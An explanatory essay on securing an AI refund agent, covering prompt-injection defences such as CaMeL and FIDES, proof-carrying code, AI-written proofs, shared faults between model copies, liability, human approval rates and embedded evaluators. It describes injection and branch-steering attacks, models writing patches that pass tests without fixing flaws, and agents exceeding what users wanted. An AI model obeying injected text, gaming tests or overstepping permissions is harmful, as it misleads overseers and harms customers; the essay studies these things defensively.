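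Once an agent reads one untrusted email, everything it does counts as untrusted, and it can no longer make payments. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in variables, much as Willison's controller does. FIDES chooses one step at a time without seeing the hidden text, whereas CaMeL writes the whole plan beforehand.

FIDES also accounts for how much information an answer can carry. A free-text answer can contain an instruction, but a yes or no carries only one bit, and a choice among a customer's four orders carries two. A policy can let the planner see such short answers. This is a good defence against smuggled instructions, but it doesn't limit the financial damage, because a one-bit answer can still decide whether to refund $62.

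Using GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues counted 152 genuine successful attacks on an ordinary agent and none on FIDES with its policies. Completion of the banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 52.5%. An ordinary agent with the same policies but no hidden variables completed 37.5%, so hiding the text recovered some of the loss.

### Why one run cannot show interference

The strictest aim of information-flow control is non-interference. Applied to integrity, it means that untrusted input makes no difference to what a system does. If T(r) is the trusted input in a run r, and A(r) the actions the system takes, then for every pair of runs r and r′

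T(r) = T(r′) ⇒ A(r) = A(r′)

Checking this definition requires comparing two runs. Suppose the shop's log shows a message about a cracked kettle, followed by a $62 refund. An agent that obeyed the message would produce this log, but so would an agent that refunds $62 to everybody. To tell them apart, we have to know what the agent would have done with a different message. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, explains that requirements about information flow always need such comparisons. Researchers call these requirements hyperproperties because they are properties of sets of runs.

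A violation of non-interference is a difference between runs, so a monitor that sees only the current run can't definitively detect one. With a deterministic server, the shop could run the agent on two messages and compare the results. A difference would disprove non-interference, but matching results would not prove it, however many pairs the shop tried. Labels avoid the comparison by marking every value that untrusted data might have influenced, even if the data made no difference.

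Even cautious labels can miss a value's dependence on input. Suppose a program sets "approved" to yes, then changes it to no if the message mentions a lawyer. If the message doesn't mention one, the line that changes the value never runs, and "approved" may keep its trusted label even though its value depended on the message. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss dependencies of this kind.

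Full non-interference would also make the refund agent useless, because refunds are supposed to depend on what customers write. CaMeL guarantees only that untrusted data can't add branches to the plan, though it can select among the existing ones. Customers' input is already limited in this way in the hand-written routine. FIDES also stops short of full non-interference. It prevents agents from copying secrets into places where outsiders can read them, but an agent's choice of steps can still reveal some secrets. If the agent asks every customer on a confidential fraud list for a photograph, and no one else, customers can work out who is on the list.

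### What a fixed plan leaves open

A plan can be correct and still run on false data. A customer may say a kettle is cracked when it isn't, and CaMeL will follow the branch for cracked kettles. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering when it is done deliberately. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, they adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A hostile web page can't add a step to such an agent's plan, but a fake button can make the agent take the wrong branch of its plan. Policies help little here because the same click can close a window or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer.

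These plans also had to be far longer, because the planner couldn't look at the screen. They contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan went unused in any given run. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieved without the restriction.

An agent can't fully plan some tasks in advance, because the steps are in the material it reads. Many AgentDojo banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to open a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks most of these, as it should, because an honest bill and a forged one both arrive as untrusted text telling the agent to pay somebody. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most defences can't support tasks that depend on what the agent reads. This weakens the case for using an agent, since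 the shop wanted one for the parcels and complaints that no prepared procedure covers.

All of this also relies on people labeling data correctly. If the shop marks the notes on an order as trusted, and its website adds customers' gift messages to those notes, a customer can write text that the system treats as the shop's own. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. That is a sensible way to test the mechanism, but a real shop doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

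People also have to write the policies, and Tallam and Miller warn that the rules can become inconsistent in a company with hundreds of tools. Willison worries that when a policy refers doubtful cases to a person, someone who gets constant requests will start approving everything. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that studies of CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems mainly count completed tasks, so the usual measurements leave out the burden of reviewing these requests.

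### Training models to resist

Developers can instead train the model to ignore instructions in the data it reads. This doesn't restrict the plan or the tasks, and newer models are much better at it. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attacks on models without CaMeL succeeded in 36.1% of runs against GPT-4.1 and in none against GPT-5.5. Adding CaMeL to GPT-5.5 therefore prevented no attacks in these tests, and it lowered the share of tasks completed by 13 percentage points.

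But real attackers can invent attacks that the benchmark did not include. Even for attacks drawn from the same source, the success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% after 949 runs without a success. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this result as evidence of general resistance, because participants in a large public competition in 2026 successfully attacked every leading model tested.

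*INFUSE* (2026) compared a defence trained into the model with two outside controls, one in the style of CaMeL and one based on Progent. Only the trained defence measurably reduced successful attacks. The two controls were the study's own adaptations, which worked at the level of shell commands, and other versions may do better. Even so, a shop that buys a "CaMeL-style" product needs to check that it keeps outside text away from whatever writes the plan, because the guarantee depends on that separation.

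The two approaches work well together. A fixed plan limits the possible steps whichever model is used, but it doesn't protect the values that the quarantined model extracts, so it helps if that model is hard to fool. For routine refunds, the shop can use a fixed plan and pay only to the original card. A customer who received only half an order may need an agent that can read everything and work out what to do. That agent can propose a refund but should not have the tool that pays it.

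## Checking the result instead of the process

An employee can approve or reject the agent's proposed refund without knowing how the agent arrived at it. Computer scientists worked out a rigorous version of this idea in the 1990s, when web browsers began to run small programs, called mobile code, that arrived with a page. The user had usually never heard of a program's author, and the program started before anyone could read it.

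### Three ways to run a stranger's program

Microsoft's browser relied on signatures. It showed the user who had signed a program and asked whether to run it. Once accepted, the program could do almost anything the user could. In 1996 the programmer Fred McLain published a correctly signed program that shut down the user's computer.

Java instead relied on a sandbox, which stopped programs running in the browser from reading the user's files or contacting any computer except the one they came from. Users no longer had to decide whether to trust the author, but the sandbox also ruled out useful programs, such as an editor for the user's own documents.

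In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula proposed that a program's author attach a mathematical proof that the program obeys the host's rules, and that the host check the proof before running the program.

| Method | What the host relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The author | Honest authors make mistakes too |
| Sandbox | The boundary | Permitted actions can still do harm, and checks during the run take time |
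| Proof | The proof checker and the host's rules | Somebody has to write the proof, and the rules may leave something out |

A company that picks a model because of the vendor's reputation is trusting the model's author. A policy engine, like any reference monitor, enforces a boundary. The third method, checking the result, is much less common for agents, though it suits them well in some tasks.

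### Proof-carrying code, step by step

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select the network traffic a user wants. Packet filters run fastest inside the operating system's kernel, where a faulty filter could damage everything else on the machine.

The paper explains the method with a simpler case. A kernel keeps a table in which each user has an entry made up of a tag and a value. A user's program may read both, but it may change the value only if the tag is not zero. Checking such a program goes like this:

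1. The host publishes a safety policy. This defines which operations are safe and what the program can take for granted when it starts. Here, the program may assume that it can read the tag and the value, and that it can write the value if the tag is not zero.
2. The producer writes a program that reads the tag, stops if it is zero, and otherwise writes a new value.
3. A fixed procedure goes through the program from the last instruction to the first and works out what would make every step safe. Writing needs permission to write the value. Because of the branch before it, the program needs that permission only if the tag is not zero. Reading the tag needs permission to read it. The full condition is

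   can read(tag) and (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ can write(value))

4. The producer proves that this condition follows from the policy's assumptions, and sends the proof with the program.
5. The host works out the condition again from the program it received and checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the host can run the program as often as it likes without further checks.

The proof is short here because the policy grants both parts of the condition. If the producer forgets to test the tag, the condition becomes "can read(tag) and can write(value)". The policy doesn't guarantee that, so no valid proof exists.

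Tampering usually makes the proof fail. If somebody changes the program and the proof in a way that still passes, the new program also obeys the policy. It is safe for the host, but it may be useless to the person who wanted it. For example, an attacker could substitute a filter that ignores every packet.

Each filter was checked once, which took one to three milliseconds. The filters then ran faster than those made by the three older methods in the comparison, one of which was a sandboxing technique that adds checks to the code. The host had to trust its policy and a simple checker, but not the filter's author or compiler. Necula and Lee generated the proofs for their filters automatically, which was easier because the filters had no loops. They considered proof-writing in general one of the most serious obstacles to practical use.

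### Answers that are easier to check than to find

The same division of labour works for a system that decides at runtime, even when the evidence is not a formal proof. Suppose an agent plans the shop's delivery round, with ten stops and a promised time for each. The stops can be visited in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and the agent may search through them, reuse yesterday's route or guess. Whichever method it uses, a short program only has to add up the driving times along the proposed route and reject it if any parcel would arrive late.

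If the driving times are right, customers get what the shop promised, however the agent found the route. The checker doesn't show that the route is the shortest, so the agent could choose one that wastes fuel. Showing that no shorter route exists takes different evidence, and often much more of it.

The shop also has to hold the result until it passes. Dantas and colleagues distinguish checks before, during and after a run. Software can check a whole plan beforehand only if the plan is complete. Checking one step at a time suits an agent that plans as it goes, but it can't cover actions the agent hasn't chosen yet. A check after the run can't prevent harm. The shop can check the delivery route before the van leaves because the route is complete by then, but an agent in a refund conversation may have sent three emails before it decides what to do about the kettle.

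### Proofs written by AI

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of a language model. Models sometimes make things up, but a proof checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. Gavran (2026) adds in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that AI increases the need for proofs, because people understand less of the code when agents write it.

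Later results have confirmed much of Kleppmann's prediction. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and a program checked all of it, as with seL4.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Anthropic worked with the company Theorem to have Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude's proofs instead cover every input up to a size limit.

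EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 compiled test programs exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers wrote into the code). There are more than 2⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ such inputs, so testing could not come close to covering them all. The work took a few weeks. The seL4 proof took far longer, but it established much more than the absence of crashes.

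*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the proof's length in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion lines, though the two may be counting different things. Either way, trust in the result depends on the kernel of Rocq, the proof assistant that checked the proofs, and on the statements Claude proved.

Besides limiting the size of the input, those statements cover only single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux. Most servers use x86 processors instead. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported what Leip believes is the first published end-to-end proof of this kind for an x86 program. Both projects prove properties of compiled programs, so users of those exact programs don't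 have to trust the compiler.

Claude also had to repair some libraries before it could prove anything about them, so those guarantees apply only to the repaired versions. It failed to prove some other targets at all.

A program can also do the wrong thing without ever crashing. A library that converts dollars to euros at last year's rate still exits normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such mistakes logic bugs, because the software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. They rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect, and a proof that a program never crashes does not rule them out.

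### Letting the agent write the program once

The shop can go further and keep the agent away from customers. The agent writes a refund program, people review it, and the shop runs the reviewed program, so the model makes all its choices before the program serves any customers.

The shop can now use every method that works on fixed code, and the results stay valid when the vendor replaces the model. CaMeL's planner also writes a program, but it writes a new one for each request. The shop uses one program for all customers, so three hours of careful review spread over 20,000 requests comes to about half a second per request.

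The shop loses some flexibility in return. The program has no branch for a parcel with half the order missing, so that case goes to an employee. If 5% of requests fall outside the program, employees get 1,000 of them a year. Ordinary code also can't interpret a message like "the second one was fine, it's the first that leaked". Customers have to fill in a form, or the shop has to keep a model to read messages and accept that it will sometimes misread one. And if the shop starts selling headphones with a different returns period, somebody has to revise and re-review the program, whereas an agent could read the new terms the same day.

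A mixed arrangement recovers part of this. The program handles routine refunds, and an agent studies the exceptions and suggests what to do. When the same exception keeps coming up, the agent drafts a new branch for people to review. This seems the best design for the shop because fewer cases should need a fresh judgement over time.

Checking the result works only if the review is thorough. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious security flaws. The models rarely fixed a flaw completely without changing the program's other behaviour. They often blocked only some of the routes an attacker could take, or added code that passed the tests without removing the underlying fault. Six difficult flaws are weak evidence about routine programming, and newer models have come out since.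 But the result illustrates a general problem with using tests to approve a program. If the model can see the tests or run them repeatedly, it may produce a program that passes them without doing what they were meant to check.

### When the specification is wrong

A proof has a similar weakness. The checker compares a program with its specification but doesn't check whether the specification describes what people wanted.

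Suppose the shop allows returns for 30 days after delivery, but the agent that writes the specification counts from the day of the order. A customer orders a kettle on 1 March, receives it on 13 March and asks to return it on 5 April. That is 23 days after delivery and 35 days after the order. The program rejects the refund, as the specification requires, so a proof that the program meets its specification is valid even though the customer is owed the money.

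Models can often get the meaning wrong when they translate ordinary language into formal language. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes a starting situation, the available actions and a goal, and a conventional planner then searches for steps that reach the goal. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL had the right meaning. The lower figure matches GPT-4o's score on Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark by Zuo and colleagues. In that study, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were grammatical and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, so most of the wrong ones would have seemed correct until somebody compared them with the request.

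GPT-4o is now several generations old, so these figures don't show how often current models get a translation wrong. They are better evidence that the easy checks miss the important mistakes. If the translated problem is solvable but mistaken, the planner will produce a correct plan for a different task from the one the user requested.

As proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty is getting the specification right. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe a software kit in formal language, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but they don't think it settles whether the code is correct, because the model also chose what to describe and what to assume. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in claiming that specifications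 need experts, but their reasoning holds up.

Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company had Claude check the mathematics in one of its papers. A mistake in the trusted base, the part that the checker takes as given, made one theorem weaker than the paper's version, though Claude happened to prove the stronger version as well. The company found most of the problems only after it built a tool to help people review the statements, where a reviewer's time is best spent.

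Fermat's Last Theorem is unusually easy to specify. It states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2, and generations of mathematicians have agreed on what that means. A returns policy is harder to specify because it has exceptions for vouchers, gifts and faulty goods, and the shop may not decide what some of them mean until a customer asks.

The shop can test a specification by running it on cases with known answers. It could apply the formal 30-day rule to last year's requests and read every case where the result differed from the employees' decision. The mistake about delivery dates would show up quickly, but a mistake in a rule about something that didn't happen last year might not. It also helps if different people or models write the specification and the program, because a single author who misunderstands the returns policy is likely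 to put the same mistake in both.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a May 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposed extending this kind of evidence to AI that acts in the world. In the proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The scheme resembles proof-carrying code, with a description of the outside world in place of one of a processor.

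Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative, because nobody understands trained models well enough to rule out faults in them.

This objection is strong against proofs about a model's weights but weaker against proofs about its output, such as a plan or a program, because the checker can ignore how the output was produced. Bloomfield and Rushby's guards also need a model of the world to decide which actions are acceptable. So the two sides disagree less about the opacity of AI than they first appear to, and the harder question is how accurate a world model can be.

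A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a proof establishes that harm has a probability of at most ε in the world model, and the model's probabilities differ from the real ones by at most d. The real probability of harm is then at most

ε + d

If ε is one in a billion and d is one in a thousand, the guarantee is about one in a thousand. A better proof can reduce ε but not d. To show that d is tiny, engineers need either a very good understanding of the surroundings or an enormous number of observations, and collecting that many observations has the same limits as testing the AI directly.

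Bloomfield and Rushby kept their verdict in their June 2025 revision, before the large AI-written proofs of 2026. Those proofs remove one reason for doubt, since writing proofs on this scale no longer takes decades of expert work. But they come from the most favourable setting. For Anthropic's libraries, the "world" was a processor with a published instruction set, a fixed amount of memory and a model of Linux. Keles is optimistic about formal verification but doesn't feel confident in a system merely because it is "formally verified", since people use that phrase for very different claims.

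"Speculative" now seems too harsh for software that interacts only with other software. It still seems right for a driverless car, whose world model would have to include a woman walking her bicycle across the road in the dark. The refund agent is closer to the software case when it handles payments, but to predict whether a customer really wanted a refund, its world model would have to include the customer.

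### Where checking runs out

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They note that most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use easily verifiable tasks, where progress has been fast. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote.

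These are early results, and the three plan to repeat the tests with better models and harnesses. One likely reason for a gap is that developers can train a model on millions of problems if a program can mark the answers, but not if an expert has to mark each one. If so, a reliable checker both improves the model during training and catches its mistakes afterwards. A research paper gets neither benefit, because no simple program can check whether its main idea is any good.

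Few of the shop's tasks are entirely open-ended, though, and it can often separate out the parts that a program can check.

| The agent's task | What a simple checker can confirm | What still takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a refund | The order, the amount and the account | Whether the customer wants one |
| Summarise the month's complaints | Every quotation is real and the totals add up | Whether the summary picks out what matters |
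| Reply to an angry customer | The order number and dates match the records | Whether the reply is fair and kind |
| Advise whether to stop selling a kettle | The sales and return figures are right | Whether stopping is a good idea |

Separating the figures from the decision based on them saves employees from checking sums and catches made-up figures before anyone acts on them. It doesn't determine whether a shop should stop selling a kettle. Someone has to decide that, and the shop has no proof that its manager will decide well, just as it has none for the software.

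## Comparing AI agents with trusted people

The shop's manager can approve a $500 refund on her own judgement. Like an agent, she decides what to do as she goes along, and nobody has proved anything about her behaviour or tested her on 3,000 requests. If the shop can trust her without being able to inspect her thinking, it may seem inconsistent to demand so much more evidence about an agent.

The comparison shows that people can reasonably rely on something whose inner workings they can't inspect. But the shop relies on both the manager's judgment and arrangements that societies developed over centuries to make human decisions safer. Some of these arrangements work much less well for software.

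| Support | With an employee | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Interviews, and references from people who worked with her | Benchmarks, and a trial on the shop's saved requests |
| Training | The shop teaches her its rules and asks questions to check | The vendor trains the model; the shop only writes instructions |
| Shared norms | She grew up among people with similar expectations | The model learned from text and from its developer's training |
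| Reputation | It follows her to her next job | It belongs mostly to the vendor |
| Separated duties | One person approves a payment and another makes it | A second agent may have the same faults |
| Supervision | Colleagues notice odd behaviour | The harness can log every action, if somebody reads the log |
| Liability | She can lose her job or face a lawsuit | Only a developer or operator can |

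An AI agent is easier to check than a person in some ways. A company can test it on 3,000 old refund requests before using it, and can keep a complete record of everything it does. No job candidate would work through that many requests before an interview, and few employees would accept such a record.

Shared norms matter most in situations that the written rules don't cover. A manager who is told to "look after good customers" understands that this doesn't include giving one of them a free oven. An agent will usually get this right too, but the shop has less reason to expect it in situations that nobody has tried. Bloomfield and Rushby include ethics and reputation among possible ways to keep an AI system's behaviour acceptable, alongside conventional calculations of safe limits. They also recommend research into shared intentionality, roughly the ability to pursue a goal together, in people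 and machines. For now, the shop has to observe the agent to find out whether it follows the norms that the shop would take for granted in a human colleague.

A person's reputation is both evidence and an incentive. A good record suggests that the manager is careful, and her wish to keep it gives her a reason to stay careful. An agent's record is also evidence, but its model's weights stay the same whether customers praise the agent or complain. The incentive applies to the vendor, which may lose business. So the shop can expect the vendor to fix faults that affect many customers, but has less reason to expect a fix for one that affects only kettles.

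### Copies of one model share faults

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of bad refunds. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they always miss the same ones, they both miss 10%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. For two reviewers with the same miss rate q, and a correlation ρ between their misses, the share that gets past both is

q² + ρq(1 − q)

With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 5.5%.

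Reviewers' mistakes can be correlated even if they never talk to each other. Suppose one bad refund in ten is hard to recognise, and two reviewers each miss 91% of the hard ones and 1% of the others, or 10% overall. Even if they judge every case separately, both will miss 0.1 × 0.91² + 0.9 × 0.01², or about 8.3%, of all bad refunds.

People who work separately can also make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million tests. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Two copies of one model are a more extreme case because they have identical weights. Random sampling or different instructions can make their answers differ, but both copies will share any gaps left by their training.

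Shared faults also make the worst outcome more likely. Suppose the shop changes its rule on vouchers, which affects 1,000 requests. Ten employees each have a 10% chance of misreading the new rule and applying it wrongly every time, and so does an agent. Either way, the average is 100 wrong decisions. But the chance that all 1,000 go wrong is one in ten billion with the employees, if they misread the rule independently, and one in ten with the agent. Fixed code has the same weakness, since the same bug affects every customer, but a reviewer can look for that bug in advance. An advantage of both the agent and the code is that the shop has to correct them only once.

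A second reviewer is more useful if it comes from another vendor, receives different information or is ordinary code. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model approves or blocks an agent's riskier actions, shows how different information can help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It received the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent couldn't talk it into a bad decision.

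This removes one cause of shared mistakes, but two Claude models may still have the same blind spots. The checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. An agent that refunds a kettle nobody wanted to return makes much the same mistake, so this kind of checker may be worst at catching the errors that the shop most needs it to catch.

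### Liability

Penalties give people a reason to be careful and give victims some redress. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the nearly 4,000-year-old Code of Hammurabi, which prescribed death for a builder whose badly built house fell and killed its owner. Nobody can fine an agent or send it to prison. A shop that uses an agent can switch it off, but this won't make the vendor's other copies more careful.

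Liability therefore has to fall on a person or company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on the airline's chatbot, which told him he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline's rules did not allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay.

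It may matter little to the customer that an agent can't be held liable, because employers usually have to pay for their employees' mistakes at work anyway. The main loss is that an agent has no personal reason to take care, as an employee does. The shop that uses the agent has such a reason but can't retrain the model. The vendor can retrain it, but doesn't deal with the shop's customers, and its contract may limit what it owes. It seems best for each to pay for what it controls, so that the shop answers for the permissions it grants and the vendor for what it promises about the model.

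Holding the right party liable also requires finding out what happened. The UK Post Office's Horizon accounting software reported shortfalls that didn't exist, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of people who ran post offices. Bloomfield and Rushby list Horizon among system failures, which they think often result from overlooking the people and institutions around a machine. Horizon was ordinary software, so fixed code doesn't guarantee that liability will work well. With an agent, investigators will need the same saved records as for a replay, plus the name of whoever granted each permission.

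### Permissions that grow with a record

Technology executives have used the comparison with employees to argue for more control over agents. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that agents need identities, permissions, sandboxes and policies that people can audit, according to The Executive Brief's *Satya Nadella says AI agents need identities, permissions, and audits like employees*. In October 2026 he argued that companies should treat models as possible insider risks.

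Comparing AI agents with people can encourage either warmth or suspicion. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) recommends treating AI as a teammate but warns that some agents may become double agents. Mannix (2026), in *Why AI agents are like staff you can’t trust*, argues that risk managers have to be more adversarial. Companies can do both, as a bank can respect its cashiers and still count the money every evening. Treating agents as insider risks is more useful for designing controls, because nobody first has to decide whether an agent means well.

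Employers also give people more authority as they build a good record. A new clerk might be allowed to refund up to $20 without approval, then up to $100 after three good months. A shop could expand an agent's permissions in the same way.

The objection is that a good record on small tasks is weak evidence of reliability on large ones. Suppose the agent handles 3,000 refunds of up to $20 without a mistake, which supports a failure rate below one in 1,000. The average loss is then at most 2 cents per request. If the shop raises the limit to $1,000 and the failure rate stays the same, the average loss could reach $1 per request. To keep it at 2 cents, the shop would need evidence of a failure rate below one in 50,000, which takes about 150,000 refunds without a mistake, or more than seven years of requests.

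The failure rate may also rise with the limit. A $1,000 refund attracts more skilful fraud than a $20 one, and a large order may have more items to mix up. A dishonest employee can behave well with small sums and then steal a large one, but the threat of prosecution gives the shop some protection. An agent can't be prosecuted, so the shop depends much more on its track record.

Before giving the agent the power to pay large refunds, the shop can get a better record of how it handles them by having it propose refunds while an employee decides them. The employee should decide before seeing the agent's proposal, or they will agree with it too easily. The shop should widen the agent's permissions first where it can reverse a mistake, and reduce them when the vendor replaces the model.

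### How carefully people approve requests

Until an agent has earned wider permissions, a person usually has to approve its actions. Approval helps only if the person reads what they are approving. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See argued that designers should aim for appropriate reliance, in which people's trust matches what a system can do. Too much trust leads people to use the system where it fails (misuse), and too little leads them to ignore it where it would help (disuse).

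Israelsen and Ahmed argue that designers should try to adjust what people do rather than how much trust they feel. They cite a study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback on a system's performance tended to increase the trust people reported. However, people's behaviour didn't match the trust they reported.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, which gives some reason for concern. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more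 requests.

Anthropic's totals also show how much the two reviewers add to each other.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The automatic check alone missed 116 commands. If each command had needed approval from both the check and the testers, 110 would still have got through. If their mistakes had been independent, about 100 would have got through, so their misses were only slightly correlated. The testers added little mainly because they blocked so few commands.

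Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product. The testers also worked in a test environment, and a developer protecting her own database would probably read more carefully. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is sensible as long as they don't also have to approve hundreds of routine commands.

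People seem to engage more when a request gives them something substantial to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. Part of the difference may be that a plan contains more to disagree with. Even so, the shop would probably do better to have an employee study five unusual refunds a day than approve all 55. It can also occasionally include an obviously bad proposal to check whether the employee is still reading.

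Users also supervise an agent differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a February 2026 Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, *Measuring agent autonomy*. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

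These users may have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble instead, which can be a reasonable way to supervise someone competent. But the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026), a reprint of the study, notes that part of the change may come from users adjusting the default settings to their preferences. Users who had bad experiences may also have left before reaching 750 sessions, which would leave a more trusting group.

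### Assessors inside AI companies

The shop can supervise its own agent but not the vendor that trains it. Investors likewise can't check a company's accounts themselves, so they rely on auditors who can see the books. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers need comparable access, because testing a finished model can miss dangers that arise while a company is developing it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

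Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face considers expertise and repeatable tests important, along with access.

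METR's first major report under close access shows why repeatability is a problem. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than "narrow" suggests.

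A committee of the UK House of Commons then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the missing material because it could help other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers can't check the conclusion themselves, so they have to rely on METR's competence and honesty.

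OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further terms from Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

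| Assessor | Access | What the company can keep out of the public report | What the assessor may disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like | Any non-public information, in the November report | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
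| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce will give its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people outside OpenAI's management will see what the public can't. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to employee-level access.

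Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The comparison with bank supervision, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also used, is weak on this last point because a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

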